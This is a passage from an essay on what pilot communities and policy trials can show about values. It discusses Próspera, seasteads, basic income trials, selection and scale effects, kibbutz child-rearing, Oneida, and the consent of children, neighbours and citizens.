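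Businesses in the zone had to deal with two authorities. Roatán's mayor closed the office of a Texas company with 37 Honduran employees because it had no municipal permit and had paid no municipal taxes. La Prensa's *Próspera denuncia ataque ilegal contra empresa extranjera que opera bajo régimen Zede* reports the zone's reply that the company was obeying the zone's rules and that charging it municipal taxes would be a crime.

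Supporters expected relief when Nasry Asfura won the November 2025 election with Donald Trump's backing, because earlier governments of his National Party had created the zones. Asfura did take Honduras back into ICSID, the World Bank body that handles such arbitrations and that Castro's government had left. La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) dates the return to 16 August 2026. But he inherited the court's ruling, and the state's lawyers kept fighting the claim. In Stone Cold Truth's openly partisan *Próspera Under Attack*, Trump's ally Roger Stone complains that the lawyers have become more aggressive than they were under Castro, and says that Roatán's local government has declared 267 of the zone's businesses illegal.

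On 15 September 2026 Próspera swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor". Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026) says his duties include enforcing the zone's rules and collecting unpaid taxes. On 21 September the state's legal office filed a criminal complaint accusing him and Jorge Colindres, the official who swore him in, of treason and usurping public functions. According to El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera*, the office argued that only the state may exercise such powers and asked prosecutors to investigate.

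The next day the company called for talks, according to El Heraldo (2026). It said it was not a party to the complaint and would not comment on it. It proposed that the two sides first agree on which rules now apply to its investment and then seek an amicable solution, and it offered to attract more than $1 billion if the government let it operate. The head of the legal office, Dagoberto Aspra, said he was willing to listen but had to enforce the court's ruling. In November the arbitration was still pending, and Honduras was paying one law firm $150,000 a year to defend it instead of two firms $840,000, according to La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026*.

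### Seasteads

Some founders hoped to avoid governments by building on the sea. Patri Friedman, an American engineer, started the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with money from Thiel. He imagined floating homes that people could tow away from a community they disliked, which would be much easier than selling a house and moving.

In 2017 the institute signed a preliminary agreement with French Polynesia for a floating settlement in its waters. Residents objected, and the government let the plan lapse in 2018. In 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his partner lived for some weeks in a floating cabin off Phuket, which they believed was outside Thailand's territory. The Thai navy called the cabin a threat to national sovereignty and seized it after they fled. The next year Elwartowski and his associates bought a cruise ship, renamed it *Satoshi*, and planned to moor it off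 Panama as a floating community. They couldn't insure it and gave up before any residents moved in.

The founders learned that states claim authority further out to sea than they had hoped, and that ships need insurers and ports. But no community formed in any of the three projects, so none showed what happens when people can move their floating homes away from their neighbours.

### Zuzalu, the Network School and Praxis

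Other founders have gathered a community before seeking territory. Balaji Srinivasan, an American technology investor, argues in *The Network State* (2022) that a community should form online around a shared moral idea, then buy land in many places and eventually seek diplomatic recognition.

In spring 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought about 200 people to a resort in Montenegro for a two-month gathering called Zuzalu. Participants ate healthy breakfasts together, exercised, and held talks on long life, cryptography and new forms of government. Buterin wanted it to last longer than a conference so that people would settle into a routine. Zuzalu tested daily life, but most of the participants already shared his interests. Nobody had to spend years raising a child or looking after a sick neighbour, and Montenegro's laws still applied.

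Srinivasan opened the Network School in Forest City in 2024. He recruited people who liked technology and self-improvement, and they paid a monthly fee for a room, meals, a gym and classes. The school lasted longer than Zuzalu, so renewals could show whether members still liked the life after the novelty wore off. Renewals would be more informative if the school also published why people left, and if someone surveyed both members and similar applicants who never moved.

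Two young Americans founded Praxis in 2019. It has recruited members online and secured pledges of money for a future city. It has considered sites on the Mediterranean, in Greenland and in California, and in 2026 it had a plan for Uruguay. Its members' enthusiasm shows what they hope for but, as with the buyers of empty flats in Forest City, it is little evidence of how they would like living there.

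### Which values did these projects test?

The projects differ a great deal in how much anyone could learn from them.

| Project | What changed | What people measured | Comparison | Published by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Trade, tax, labour and land rules | Output, investment and population | Other Chinese cities | Many economic studies |
| Próspera | Company taxes, choice of regulation, arbitration | Companies, residents and jobs, by the company's count | None in its figures | Mostly legal and political analysis |
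| Seasteads | Distance from any government | Little besides how soon each project ended | None | Press reports |
| Zuzalu | Company, meals and routine for two months | Participants' impressions | None | Mostly participants' own accounts |
| Network School | Communal living, exercise and classes | Mainly membership | None | Press visits |
| Praxis | Nothing yet on the ground | Members and promised money | None | Press reports |

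Shenzhen and Próspera changed the rules for businesses much more than they changed how people lived. An accountant could move to Próspera, pay less tax and otherwise spend her days as she did in Chicago. If she was pleased, we would know that she liked low taxes, but not whether a society should have them, because she might rely on roads, schools and universities that other people's taxes had paid for.

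But Próspera's supporters also have a moral idea, that people should live under rules they have agreed to by contract. García Rodríguez describes the zone as an experiment to see whether the state can be eliminated. A test of that idea would have to show what happens to residents who depend on contracts when things go wrong, such as when they lose a job, can't pay an insurance premium or fall out with a company that is their employer, insurer and landlord. The number of registered companies doesn't show how those residents fare.

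Zuzalu and the Network School came closer to Mill's experiments in living, because their members changed what they did all day and with whom. But they had chosen each other and had little to lose by going home. They could learn whether they enjoyed living among ambitious people who exercise a lot, and many probably did, but they had less chance to learn whether a community built on ambition is kind to members who fail.

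### When the host ends the trial

Próspera's law lasted less than two years after the zone was formally established in 2020, so its supporters can reasonably say that nobody has seen what its rules would have done. Brimen told La Prensa that the loss of the legal framework kept away about $1 billion of investment and at least 10,000 jobs. We can't check that estimate by looking at how the zone did after 2022, because any business that arrived then had to accept an unusual legal risk. For the same reason, the half-built town isn't evidence against choosing one's own regulations.

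A critic could reply that the repeal, unlike the fire at Brook Farm, counts as a result of the trial. Congress passed the law that created the zones after dismissing judges who had rejected an earlier version, so the founders had good reason to expect trouble. This is a fair criticism of their political judgement. The repeal shows that a zone can fail without lasting support in its host country, but it doesn't show whether insurers can replace inspectors in a zone that has that support.

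The longer a trial has to run, the more likely an election is to end it. Suppose each presidential election has a 25% chance of producing a government that closes the zone. Honduras holds one every four years, so a trial of a new method of raising children, which needs twenty years, would have to survive five elections and would have about a 24% chance of doing so. A zone that needed the full fifty years of its guarantee would face twelve elections and have about a 3% chance of surviving them.

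The zones that survive will also be an unrepresentative sample. A government is more likely to close a zone with its own courts than one that only charges lower import duties. Someone comparing the survivors might conclude that small changes work best, even though governments had ended the larger ones before anyone could see their results.

Romer meant his guarantor to prevent this. Próspera's investors relied on treaties instead, but even if an arbitration tribunal awards them money, the missing years of evidence will still be lost. Under a strong guarantee, stopping a trial could cost a country billions of dollars, so its voters may have to put up with a failed one for decades. A fixed term of, say, twenty years, with an agreed price for ending it early, would give investors some protection without binding the country for two generations.

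Olivier Janssens, a Belgian bitcoin investor, is trying to win local support for a new zone in the Caribbean by paying residents. The zone, called Destiny, would cover up to 12% of the island of Nevis and have its own courts and security force. Bloomberg's *Tech Investor Wants a Self-Governing, Tax-Free Island for the Rich* describes a draft agreement under which 5% of companies' net profits from the zone would go directly to the island's roughly 13,000 residents. If those profits came to $100 million a year, each resident would get about $385. The island's assembly would also have to approve the zone's internal laws. Opponents still fear land seizures and environmental damage, according to AP's *Tiny Caribbean island turns to Bitcoin tycoon to help save its economy*. The payments could keep the zone open long enough to produce results, but they would also make its popularity harder to interpret,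 because islanders who disliked its rules might still vote to keep it for the money.

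## When does a small trial tell you how a whole society would fare?

If a pilot community lasts long enough for its members to judge it, and they are better off than before, their government may want to give everyone the same rules. Whether that would be wise depends partly on who the members are.

A way of life might make 10% of people better off by 4 points on a well-being scale and everyone else worse off by 1. Suppose people can roughly tell which group they are in, so 80% of the pilot's volunteers come from the first group. The average change in the pilot would be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = +3.0. If the whole society lived this way, the average change would be 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5.

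This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who join or stay in a trial differ from everyone else. A control group doesn't necessarily remove it. If researchers drew lots to decide which 100 of 200 volunteers joined, then compared the two halves, they would still find a gain of about 3.0, because the lottery makes the halves similar to each other but not to the rest of society. If they knew which trait made people flourish, they could correct the average by weighting people with and without it by their shares of society, but they usually don't know this about an unfamiliar way of life.

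If the life will be open only to people who choose it, +3.0 is the more useful number. Later volunteers may be less well suited to it than those in the pilot, but their average will stay positive as long as more than 20% of them are people who benefit. If only the people who benefit joined, society's average would rise by 0.4. So a pilot monastery can be a fair guide for future monks. A pilot of a new property law or school system is a much worse guide, because everyone would have to live with the result.

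### Which places officials choose

Governments also choose where to try out policies. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments in China since 1980. In 80.7% of them, the trial sites were richer on average than the places that didn't take part. In about half, the difference was too large to put down to chance. Yet the commission that oversees many of these trials says the sites should be representative.

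Officials had reasons to favour richer places for trials. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were more likely to be promoted. When a new minister had previously worked in a province, the ministry gave that province 28.8% more trials. Wang and Yang estimate that such incentives explain nearly half of the bias towards richer places.

Local governments also tried harder during trials, spending about 5% more on whatever the policy concerned. Other places didn't increase their spending when the policy went national. On average, the policies' effects on economic growth were 74% smaller outside the trial sites.

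The central government didn't fully allow for any of this. If a windfall unrelated to the policy doubled a trial county's income from land in a year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. Wang and Yang (2025) report the same general pattern in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

Trials at favourable sites can be useful. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) points out that Beijing usually leaves the details of a policy to the trial sites, so capable local governments may work out how to run it and pass on what they learn. Similarly, unusually patient villagers might invent a good method of holding meetings that less patient people could copy. Such trials can help people find a workable version of an idea, but they don't show how well it would work for most people.

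### Trials that people know will end

A basic income is a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. It puts into practice the idea that nobody should have to earn the right to basic necessities. Critics worry that people will stop working, and a short trial is a poor way to find out whether they would.

In the mid-1970s, the governments of Canada and Manitoba ran a trial called Mincome, which guaranteed poorer households a minimum income for three years. Men worked about 1% fewer hours, wives 3% and unmarried women 5%. In the town of Dauphin, a household lost 50 cents of its payment for every extra dollar it earned. Someone earning $4 an hour therefore kept $2 during the trial but would keep all $4 afterwards, so taking time off to study or have a baby cost her half as much in lost income during the trial. A permanent scheme would give her no such reason to take the time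 off early, so Mincome may have overstated how much people would cut their work. It may also have understated the cut, because few people would abandon a career for three years of payments.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent trial in two American states. It randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The revised abstract reports that the recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year compared with the control group's. The first version of the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), put the fall at $1,500 and also reported a drop of 2.0 percentage points in the share of people working or looking for work.

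These payments came to $36,000. Someone who spread that evenly over the next forty years would have only $75 a month, so she might respond much less than she would to $1,000 a month for life. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but not afterwards. They may have got used to the money or begun to worry about losing it, and a three-year trial can't easily separate these explanations.

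Running more short trials wouldn't show how people would respond to a permanent income. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. In the 30 randomised trials that published results on employment, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that temporary payments don't reduce employment, but recipients in all of these pilots could expect the money to stop.

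A trial in Kenya measured how much the length of the promise matters. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. In 44 villages, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult monthly payments worth about $0.75 a day for twelve years. In 80 it promised the same payments for two years, and in 71 it gave each adult about $500 at the start. The other 100 villages received nothing. The researchers returned after roughly two years, when adults in all three paid groups had received similar amounts. Any difference between the two-year and twelve-year villages therefore came mainly from the payments people expected later. The table gives the change relative to the average unpaid village, calculated from the published figures.

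| | Two-year promise | Twelve-year promise | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +5% | +14% | +20% |
| Their revenue | +15% | +41% | +72% |
| Their revenue minus costs | +27% | +52% | +65% |

The trial was too small to rule out that chance explained the differences between the two-year and twelve-year villages, but the differences make sense. People with ten more years of payments ahead put much more into savings clubs, whose members take turns to receive the pot, and could plan to start a shop. But an index of children's body measurements improved only in the two-year villages. A researcher who had run only the two-year trial might have wrongly concluded that a basic income does little for business and a lot for children's growth.

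People didn't work fewer hours overall in any of the groups, which is evidence against the critics' fear, at least in poor villages. But Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, later found that recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses, although they were still somewhat less hungry and depressed than people in villages that received no payments.

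### Effects that appear only at scale

Suppose 200 people are competing for 100 jobs, and half of them take a training course. If 60 of the trained people and 40 of the others find work, the course seems to raise a person's chances by 20 percentage points. But if everyone takes it, there are still only 100 jobs, so each person's chance is 50%, the same as without the course. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) cites research by Crépon and colleagues showing that most of the benefit of French job-training programmes came at the expense of people who hadn't been trained.

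Effects on other people can also be good. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya. They randomly divided an area of 653 villages into zones where two-thirds of the villages received money and zones where one-third did, so that they could measure the effect of payments in nearby villages.

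Eighteen months later, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more, roughly the same increase as among the recipients. The recipients had spent the money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages. Someone who had only compared recipients with their neighbours might therefore have concluded that the money made almost no difference. Each dollar generated about $2.50 of local economic activity, and prices rose by only 0.1%. Egger and colleagues suspect that businesses had spare capacity. The average one served 1.9 customers an hour, so a mill owner could grind more grain without buying another mill. If businesses had already been busy, prices might have risen instead.

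Other places have had different results. In a Rwandan trial, *Cash versus Kind* (2021) found that after some households received large payments, savings fell across whole villages and village consumption, if anything, fell too. Results can also depend on how many people take part. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) discusses an earlier Kenyan trial that paid half the households in each chosen village, and explains that the trial can't show what would happen if every household were paid.

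Social norms can change with scale too. Most of Mincome's participants in Winnipeg lived among people who weren't in the trial, but in Dauphin everyone could claim if their income was low enough. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) found that the share of people in work or looking for it fell by about 11 percentage points in Dauphin. They attributed nearly 30% of the fall to living in a town where everyone was eligible. Someone may find it easier to stop working if her neighbours have stopped too. Vivalt's recipients were unlikely to experience this, because hardly anyone around them was getting $1,000 a month.

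The difference between a small trial and a whole society matters even more for values that people can hardly practise alone. One household that gives up private property still has to lock its doors. If a whole country gave it up, people might trust each other more, or they might all leave repairs to someone else.

### What the surrounding society supplies

A pacifist village can live in peace for a century in a country that has an army. Its members may learn a lot about settling quarrels without violence, but they won't learn what would happen if the country disarmed. Shaker villages also depended on the society around them. Shakers were celibate, so their villages needed new members from outside, and a whole nation of Shakers would have died out within a lifetime.

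Outside donors funded the payments in the Kenyan trials, so the villagers didn't have to. In villages promised payments for twelve years, the money equaled about 11% of what households spent in villages that received no payments. If the villagers had funded the payments through their own taxes, the average household would have paid in as much as it took out. Poorer households might still have gained, and everyone might have valued the security, but shops wouldn't have had as much new spending.

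The villages also depended on their neighbours for goods and labour. Banerjee and colleagues say that much of the growth came from shops selling things made elsewhere. When villagers left paid farm work to run their own businesses, workers from outside seem to have taken those jobs. If every village in Kenya had received money at once, some of those workers would have opened shops instead.

### The next generation

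Founders choose to join their community, but their children are born into it. If being suited to the way of life in the opening example doesn't run in families at all, only 10% of the founders' children will be suited to it, and the community's average will fall from +3.0 to −0.5 in one generation, even if the rules stay the same. If suitability is partly inherited, so that 45% of the children have it, the average will be 0.45 × 4 − 0.55 × 1 = +1.25.

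So the children are in one way a better sample of the wider society than their parents were, but they are harder to learn from because the community raised them. If they turn out happier than this calculation predicts, their upbringing may have helped them flourish, or they may have adapted to the only life they know.

Few trials of basic income last long enough to follow children into adulthood. A baby born in one of the Kenyan villages when the payments began will be twelve when the longest-running payments are due to end. Some of the best evidence comes from a policy that nobody designed as a trial. In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, began to share casino profits among its members, with no planned end. Researchers were already following local children. The economist Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) found that in the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a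 year led to about one more year of education by age 21.

People's values may change more slowly than their spending. A summary in *New Research* of another paper from Vivalt's trial emphasises that participants' political views were durable, although there was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. Three years of payments may be too short to change what adults believe about work. Children who had never known anyone who needed a job might grow up with quite different beliefs.

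### Designing a better trial

Randomly assigning whole villages to the new rules removes most of the selection effect, because if everyone in a village takes part, the trial includes people who would never have volunteered. Even letting the central government assign sites seems to help, since Wang and Yang found that assigned sites were more representative than sites chosen partly from volunteers.

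Organisers who can afford to run a trial in only three villages may do better to choose them deliberately, because three villages picked at random could all be on the coast. For a programme involving migrants in Bangladesh, *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) estimates that the worst combination of trial sites would lead to only about 13% of the welfare that the best would. However organisers choose the sites, they should keep budgets and staffing at levels the whole country could afford. Otherwise, local officials can still inflate the results by trying harder.

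Long guarantees deal with the problem of temporary trials and give researchers more time to observe children. They are expensive, but the Kenyan design suggests a compromise in which a few villages get a long guarantee and many get a short one. Comparing the two groups shows roughly how far the short trials mislead, so researchers can adjust the results. However, even a twelve-year guarantee only approximates a permanent right, and a community testing a new form of marriage or upbringing would need a much longer one.

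Staged expansion is the best way to find effects of scale. Organisers can start with a village, then expand to a cluster of villages and then to a region, checking at each stage whether wages, prices and habits change. They can also have participants pay a growing share of the costs through taxes, so that the trial relies less on outside funding. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) offers a method for using the results of one wave of a trial to design the next, so that it provides the most useful information for choosing a policy.

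China's trial of a reform that gave counties more control over their budgets shows why the later stages of a trial matter. The first counties to take part were mostly rich, and richer counties benefited. As the trial spread to poorer counties, their economies did worse. If the trial had stopped expanding after the first two years, almost all its results would have been good. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform's net effect on the whole country would have been about zero, with some counties gaining and others losing. The government ended the trial in 2015 without extending it nationwide.

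Expanding a trial in stages can't remove every uncertainty. A region that disarms is still protected by the national army, so its experience can't show how the country would fare without one. Finding out would require the whole country to disarm, which would no longer be a trial. Each stage also makes the policy harder to reverse, because more people have rearranged their lives around it.

Organisers should also publish beforehand what would count as failure. This makes bad results harder to explain away, though it doesn't make a trial more representative or last longer. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues set out the American trial's design and planned analysis in *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, and the Kenyan team registered ten sets of outcomes in advance. In China, by contrast, officials rarely cancel a failed trial openly and usually stop expanding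 it instead.

The founders of a village with common property might announce that they will consider the village a failure if more than a third of the members leave within ten years, provided that leavers can take a fair share of the property with them. They should also set a limit on how badly the worst-off members may fare, because the average can be +3.0 even when a fifth of the members are worse off. If they later discover a benefit they hadn't thought to measure, they can report it, but they should still admit it if more than a third of the members left.

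## Who may be placed in a value experiment without having chosen it?

Founders who say beforehand what would count as failure have at least agreed to the trial. Their children haven't, and neither have the people who already lived nearby or, when a government runs the trial, most of the citizens it affects. Mill's defence of experiments in living hardly covers these people, because he had in mind adults who take the risks mainly on themselves. Simulated participants couldn't consent to being created either, but unlike living people, they may not be capable of being wronged.

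### Infants in the children's house

For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutz children slept in a children's house instead of with their parents. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes the founders' reasons. In the early years, the children had the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults lived in tents on rationed food. The founders also wanted to free women from child care, weaken parents' absolute authority, and raise people who were used to sharing. At night two watchwomen looked after every child under 12, partly by intercom, and a new pair took over each week. None of the 183 societies in a worldwide sample had infants sleep away from their parents, so the founders had little experience to learn from.

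By the 1980s some kibbutzim let children sleep at home, so researchers could compare home and communal sleeping. Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, studied 23 infants who slept communally and 25 who slept at home, all aged 14 to 22 months. They used a standard test called the Strange Situation, in which the mother twice leaves the infant for three minutes and researchers watch how the infant responds when she returns. A securely attached infant may be upset but soon calms down. An ambivalent infant reaches for her but also resists her. The raters didn't know where each infant slept.

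Sagi and colleagues classed 80% of the infants who slept at home as securely attached, but only 48% of those who slept communally. The two groups had similar temperaments and similar care during the day, and their mothers played with them equally well. The researchers think the nights made the difference. When an infant who slept communally cried at night, a near-stranger came, so the infant couldn't count on the mother who was responsive by day. In a later study by Sagi and others, mothers' own attachment patterns matched their infants' in 76% of the pairs who slept at home but only 40% of the communal ones, which suggests that the sleeping arrangement overrode the mother's influence.

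These families were not assigned at random, and the samples were small. If four more of the communal infants had been secure, their rate would have been 65%, and chance could easily have explained the rest of the gap. All the kibbutzim that kept communal sleeping voted to give it up within two years of the study, and many had waited mainly because they couldn't afford larger homes. This is evidence against the suspicion that their parents were less devoted. An earlier study of 85 communal infants also found a low rate, 59%. But the result concerns nights with unfamiliar, changing staff, and *Attachment Goes to Court* points out that it is not evidence about nights with a separated parent.

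An insecure infant doesn't necessarily become an unhappy adult. *A "natural experiment" in childrearing ecologies and adolescents' attachment and separation representations* (2001) compared 131 adolescents. Those who had slept communally throughout childhood coped less well with imagined separations than the others, but those who had moved home before the age of six resembled adolescents from cities. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran (2020), in *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood*, surveyed 1,185 adults, 735 of whom had grown up with communal sleeping. Most of the 735 reported as much intimacy and emotional skill as people raised elsewhere. Among adults with low self-esteem and poor attachment, however, those from the kibbutz reported less intimacy and emotional skill than the others. These are self-reports, and the upbringing may have affected self-esteem too, but the pattern suggests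 that communal sleeping harmed a vulnerable minority and that an average would hide this harm.

In *Attachment in context*, a 1994 talk, van IJzendoorn says collective education failed to achieve its founders' ambition, since it produced no new type of human being and kibbutz families grew stronger. He also credits it with giving every child excellent daytime care long before other countries took group care seriously. Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, go further and argue that communal sleeping was bound to end because it went against what most parents and children need. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, since the practice lasted about seventy years and declined partly because kibbutzim could afford bigger houses.

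Correction seems to have come too slowly for the people who needed it. Members had doubts in the 1950s, but most kibbutzim changed only decades later. Baram, the last to hold out, voted 134 to 27 to abandon the children's houses after pressure from young mothers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents*. Infants had no vote, and by the time they grew up and got one, they could use it only to help other children. The psychoanalyst Ofrit Shapira Berman, who grew up on a kibbutz, remembers that her "days were beautiful and rich in experiences while nights were almost pure terror".

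### Selected births at Oneida

John Humphrey Noyes's experiment at the Oneida Community covered which children would be born as well as how they would be raised. In 1869 he began what he called stirpiculture, an attempt to breed more spiritual people. Noyes, and later a committee, decided which members could have children together. The women who took part pledged to put aside any feelings about childbearing that might hinder his choices. About 58 children were born over the next decade, and Noyes fathered around ten of them.

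After infancy the children moved to their own wing, where the staff discouraged any special love between mother and child. Pierrepont Noyes, one of the founder's sons, described a mostly happy childhood in his memoir, but also remembered losing visits to his mother because he had grown too attached to her.

Relatives later reported that only six of the children had died by 1921, far fewer than expected from life tables. But Oneida was rich, clean and well fed, and nobody raised a comparison group of children from unselected parents in the same house. Long life was also not Noyes's goal.

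The children can't easily complain about the selection itself. If the committee had matched their parents differently, these children would never have existed, and others would have been born instead. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It doesn't excuse what happened after birth, because a boy could have spent more time with his mother and still been the same boy. Nor does it settle whether the committee wronged the women, who had given their consent, but to a man they believed spoke for God.

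### An open future

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg described rights that only adults can exercise, such as choosing a career or a religion, but that other people can violate while the person is still a child. For example, parents who never let their daughter learn to read stop her from becoming a doctor when she grows up. Feinberg says adults hold such rights in trust for the child.

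He tested the idea on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers refused to send theirs after the eighth grade because they thought high school would draw them away from the farm and the faith. The Court sided with the fathers. It was impressed that the Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for centuries, and it noted that the dispute concerned only a year or two of schooling. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that only one of the children had testified about what she wanted. Another, he wrote, might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer".

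Feinberg agreed that two more years of school would open few careers and might do serious damage to the Amish community. But he thought the Court had shown little interest in the children who might want to leave the community. A new commune would have an even weaker case than the Amish, since it has no centuries-long record of how its children turn out as adults.

The best-known reply is that every upbringing places a child in a way of life she didn't choose. A girl who practises the violin three hours a day can't also train as a gymnast, and one who tries each activity for only a month never finds out what it is like to be good at something. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued along these lines in 2003. A secular suburban childhood also closes off options, since few children raised this way later enter a monastery.

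This defeats the demand that parents keep as many options open as possible, but not the more modest demand that a child learn to read, know that other people live differently, and be able to earn a living among them. The reply also leaves out a difference between suburbs and new communes. Nobody ran a controlled trial of suburban childhood, but millions of adults have been through it and can say what it did to them. Parents who raise a child by an untried method are taking a risk on her behalf that they can't describe.

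### When leaving protects people

If a child does grow up able to leave, that freedom may protect her as an adult, but how much depends on what she can take with her. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a claim by several men whom a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled for joining another church. Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who own everything in common, and the men wanted a share of the property they had spent their lives working for. The majority refused because the colony's articles, which the men had accepted, gave its assets to the colony and allowed only church members to belong. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented because he thought freedom of religion had to include the freedom to change one's religion, and that men who would lose everything by doing so hardly had that freedom.

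The majority's decision protects the colony as well as its leaders. Suppose 100 adults own land and equipment worth $5 million. If everyone who leaves can claim an equal share, ten departures in one year will cost $500,000, and the colony may have to sell a tenth of its farm. A fixed payment of $15,000 each, enough to rent a room and look for work, would cost $150,000 for the same ten people. The members who stayed would be poorer than if leavers got nothing, but their staying would be better evidence that they liked the life.

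Money isn't always the main obstacle to leaving. In a 2002 article, the political philosopher Susan Okin criticised Kukathas and others who rely on a formal right to leave. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier, and learn from childhood that they are expected to obey. By the time a woman is legally free to go, she may have three children, no trade, and little idea that she could live otherwise. Okin adds that complaints are taken seriously when they come from people who can credibly threaten to leave. So the members least able to leave also have the least influence. And a woman may love her religion and want only fairer treatment within it, which the right to leave doesn't give her.

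The freedom to leave best protects an adult who knows what else is available, can support herself, and notices the harm before it is done. A childless engineer who moved to a commune at thirty and dislikes the meetings is one example. An infant meets none of these conditions. Neighbours may meet all of them and still have a complaint, because they lived there before the community arrived.

### Crawfish Rock

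Crawfish Rock is a fishing village of a few hundred people, most of them English-speaking Black islanders, beside Próspera on Roatán. Its leaders said the developers had presented the project as tourism, and that they learned only later that it was a zone with its own laws. They were most alarmed that the law let the state expropriate land for such zones. The law required a local referendum only in more densely populated areas, so the villagers never got a vote.

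The developers answered that they had bought their land from willing sellers, that they would never accept land the state had seized, and that the villagers would stay under ordinary Honduran law unless they chose to join. They also created jobs, which the company describes in El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) as the best paid of any jurisdiction in the country. According to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), supporters see a private government that can compete with state bureaucracies, while critics see an enclave of corporate power with little democratic control.

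The higher wages are a real benefit, but they don't answer the complaint about expropriation. Villagers had to trust the company to keep its promise, and a future owner or government to respect it. A legal ban would have made that trust unnecessary. The company never took anyone's house, but that doesn't show that the fear was foolish. The zone has since lost its legal basis, though the company disputes this, and the wider argument continues. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) reports that popular movements were mobilising in October against what they see as a surrender of national sovereignty.

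### Gainesboro

The newcomers to Gainesboro, Tennessee, a town of about 900, have no special laws. Josh Abbotoy's company, Ridgerunner, has bought land nearby for dozens of homes around a farm and a church. He describes it as an affinity-based community for people who value faith, family and freedom, according to El Mostrador's *Deroguen el siglo XX* (2026). Two of his first customers, the podcasters Andrew Isker and C. Jay Engel, call themselves Christian nationalists. They question whether women's suffrage and the civil rights movement were good ideas, and they want mass deportations that would include legal immigrants. Isker has told listeners how valuable it would be to influence county commissioners and the sheriff. One resident, Nan Coons, says it is frightening not to know what the newcomers are capable of. Abbotoy, who doesn't call himself a Christian nationalist, thinks such fears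 are exaggerated.

Critics and settlers also disagree about whom the project is for. Engel uses "heritage Americans" for people with long Anglo-Protestant ancestry in the country. He says the term doesn't explicitly mean white people, though he acknowledges a strong ethnic correlation. In *Charter Cities and the Desire for Social and Ideological Conformity*, the journalist Katherine Stewart (2026) says it means white Americans with an intolerant form of Christianity. She sees the venture mainly as land speculation.

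By September 2026 the developers' land covered more acres than the town, according to NewsChannel 5's *Proposed drone manufacturing facility sparks intense backlash in tiny Tennessee town*. Abbotoy asked the town board to sell a former shirt factory behind City Hall to a company that would build drone motors for the US military. He promised 40 jobs and more than $300,000 a year in state and local taxes, and urged the board to put "paychecks over politics". Some residents welcomed the jobs. Others suspected the plan was a way to get the building, since opponents had already blocked purchases downtown. The man behind the factory admitted he had no military contracts, and Abbotoy said he couldn't guarantee that every job would go to a local person.

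Residents can't reasonably claim a right to keep people out because of their opinions. If they had one, the clergy who campaigned against Oneida would have been entitled to stop it from opening, and few towns would ever have accepted the Amish. Their stronger objection is that newcomers could change who wins local votes. If 300 residents usually vote and they split 165 to 135 on some question, fifty new households with two voters each could raise the minority's 135 votes to 235, a majority. People who never joined the community would then live partly by its values.

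However, winning elections is a legitimate way to change a town, and the residents can campaign and vote too. Local officials also can't take away women's votes or anyone's civil rights, even if a podcaster hopes they will. The people of Gainesboro have more protection than those of Crawfish Rock had, since they could fill a public meeting and put their objections to a board they had elected.

### Experiments on citizens

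A government testing a policy often can't get consent from everyone affected. In 2018, the philosopher Douglas MacKay proposed a standard for such trials called policy equipoise, which he adapted from medicine. Doctors may randomly assign patients to two treatments if the medical community is genuinely divided about which is better. Under MacKay's standard, every group in a trial, including the control group, must get a policy that experts either know is better than the best proven alternative or reasonably disagree about whether it is. The alternative has to be one that the government could morally and practically provide, and keep providing.

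This last condition explains why a control group in a basic income trial can fairly receive very little. If the state can't afford $1,000 a month for everyone, the control group isn't missing something it could otherwise have had. But it would be wrong to withhold a cheap vaccine that experts already know works, just to measure its effect more precisely.

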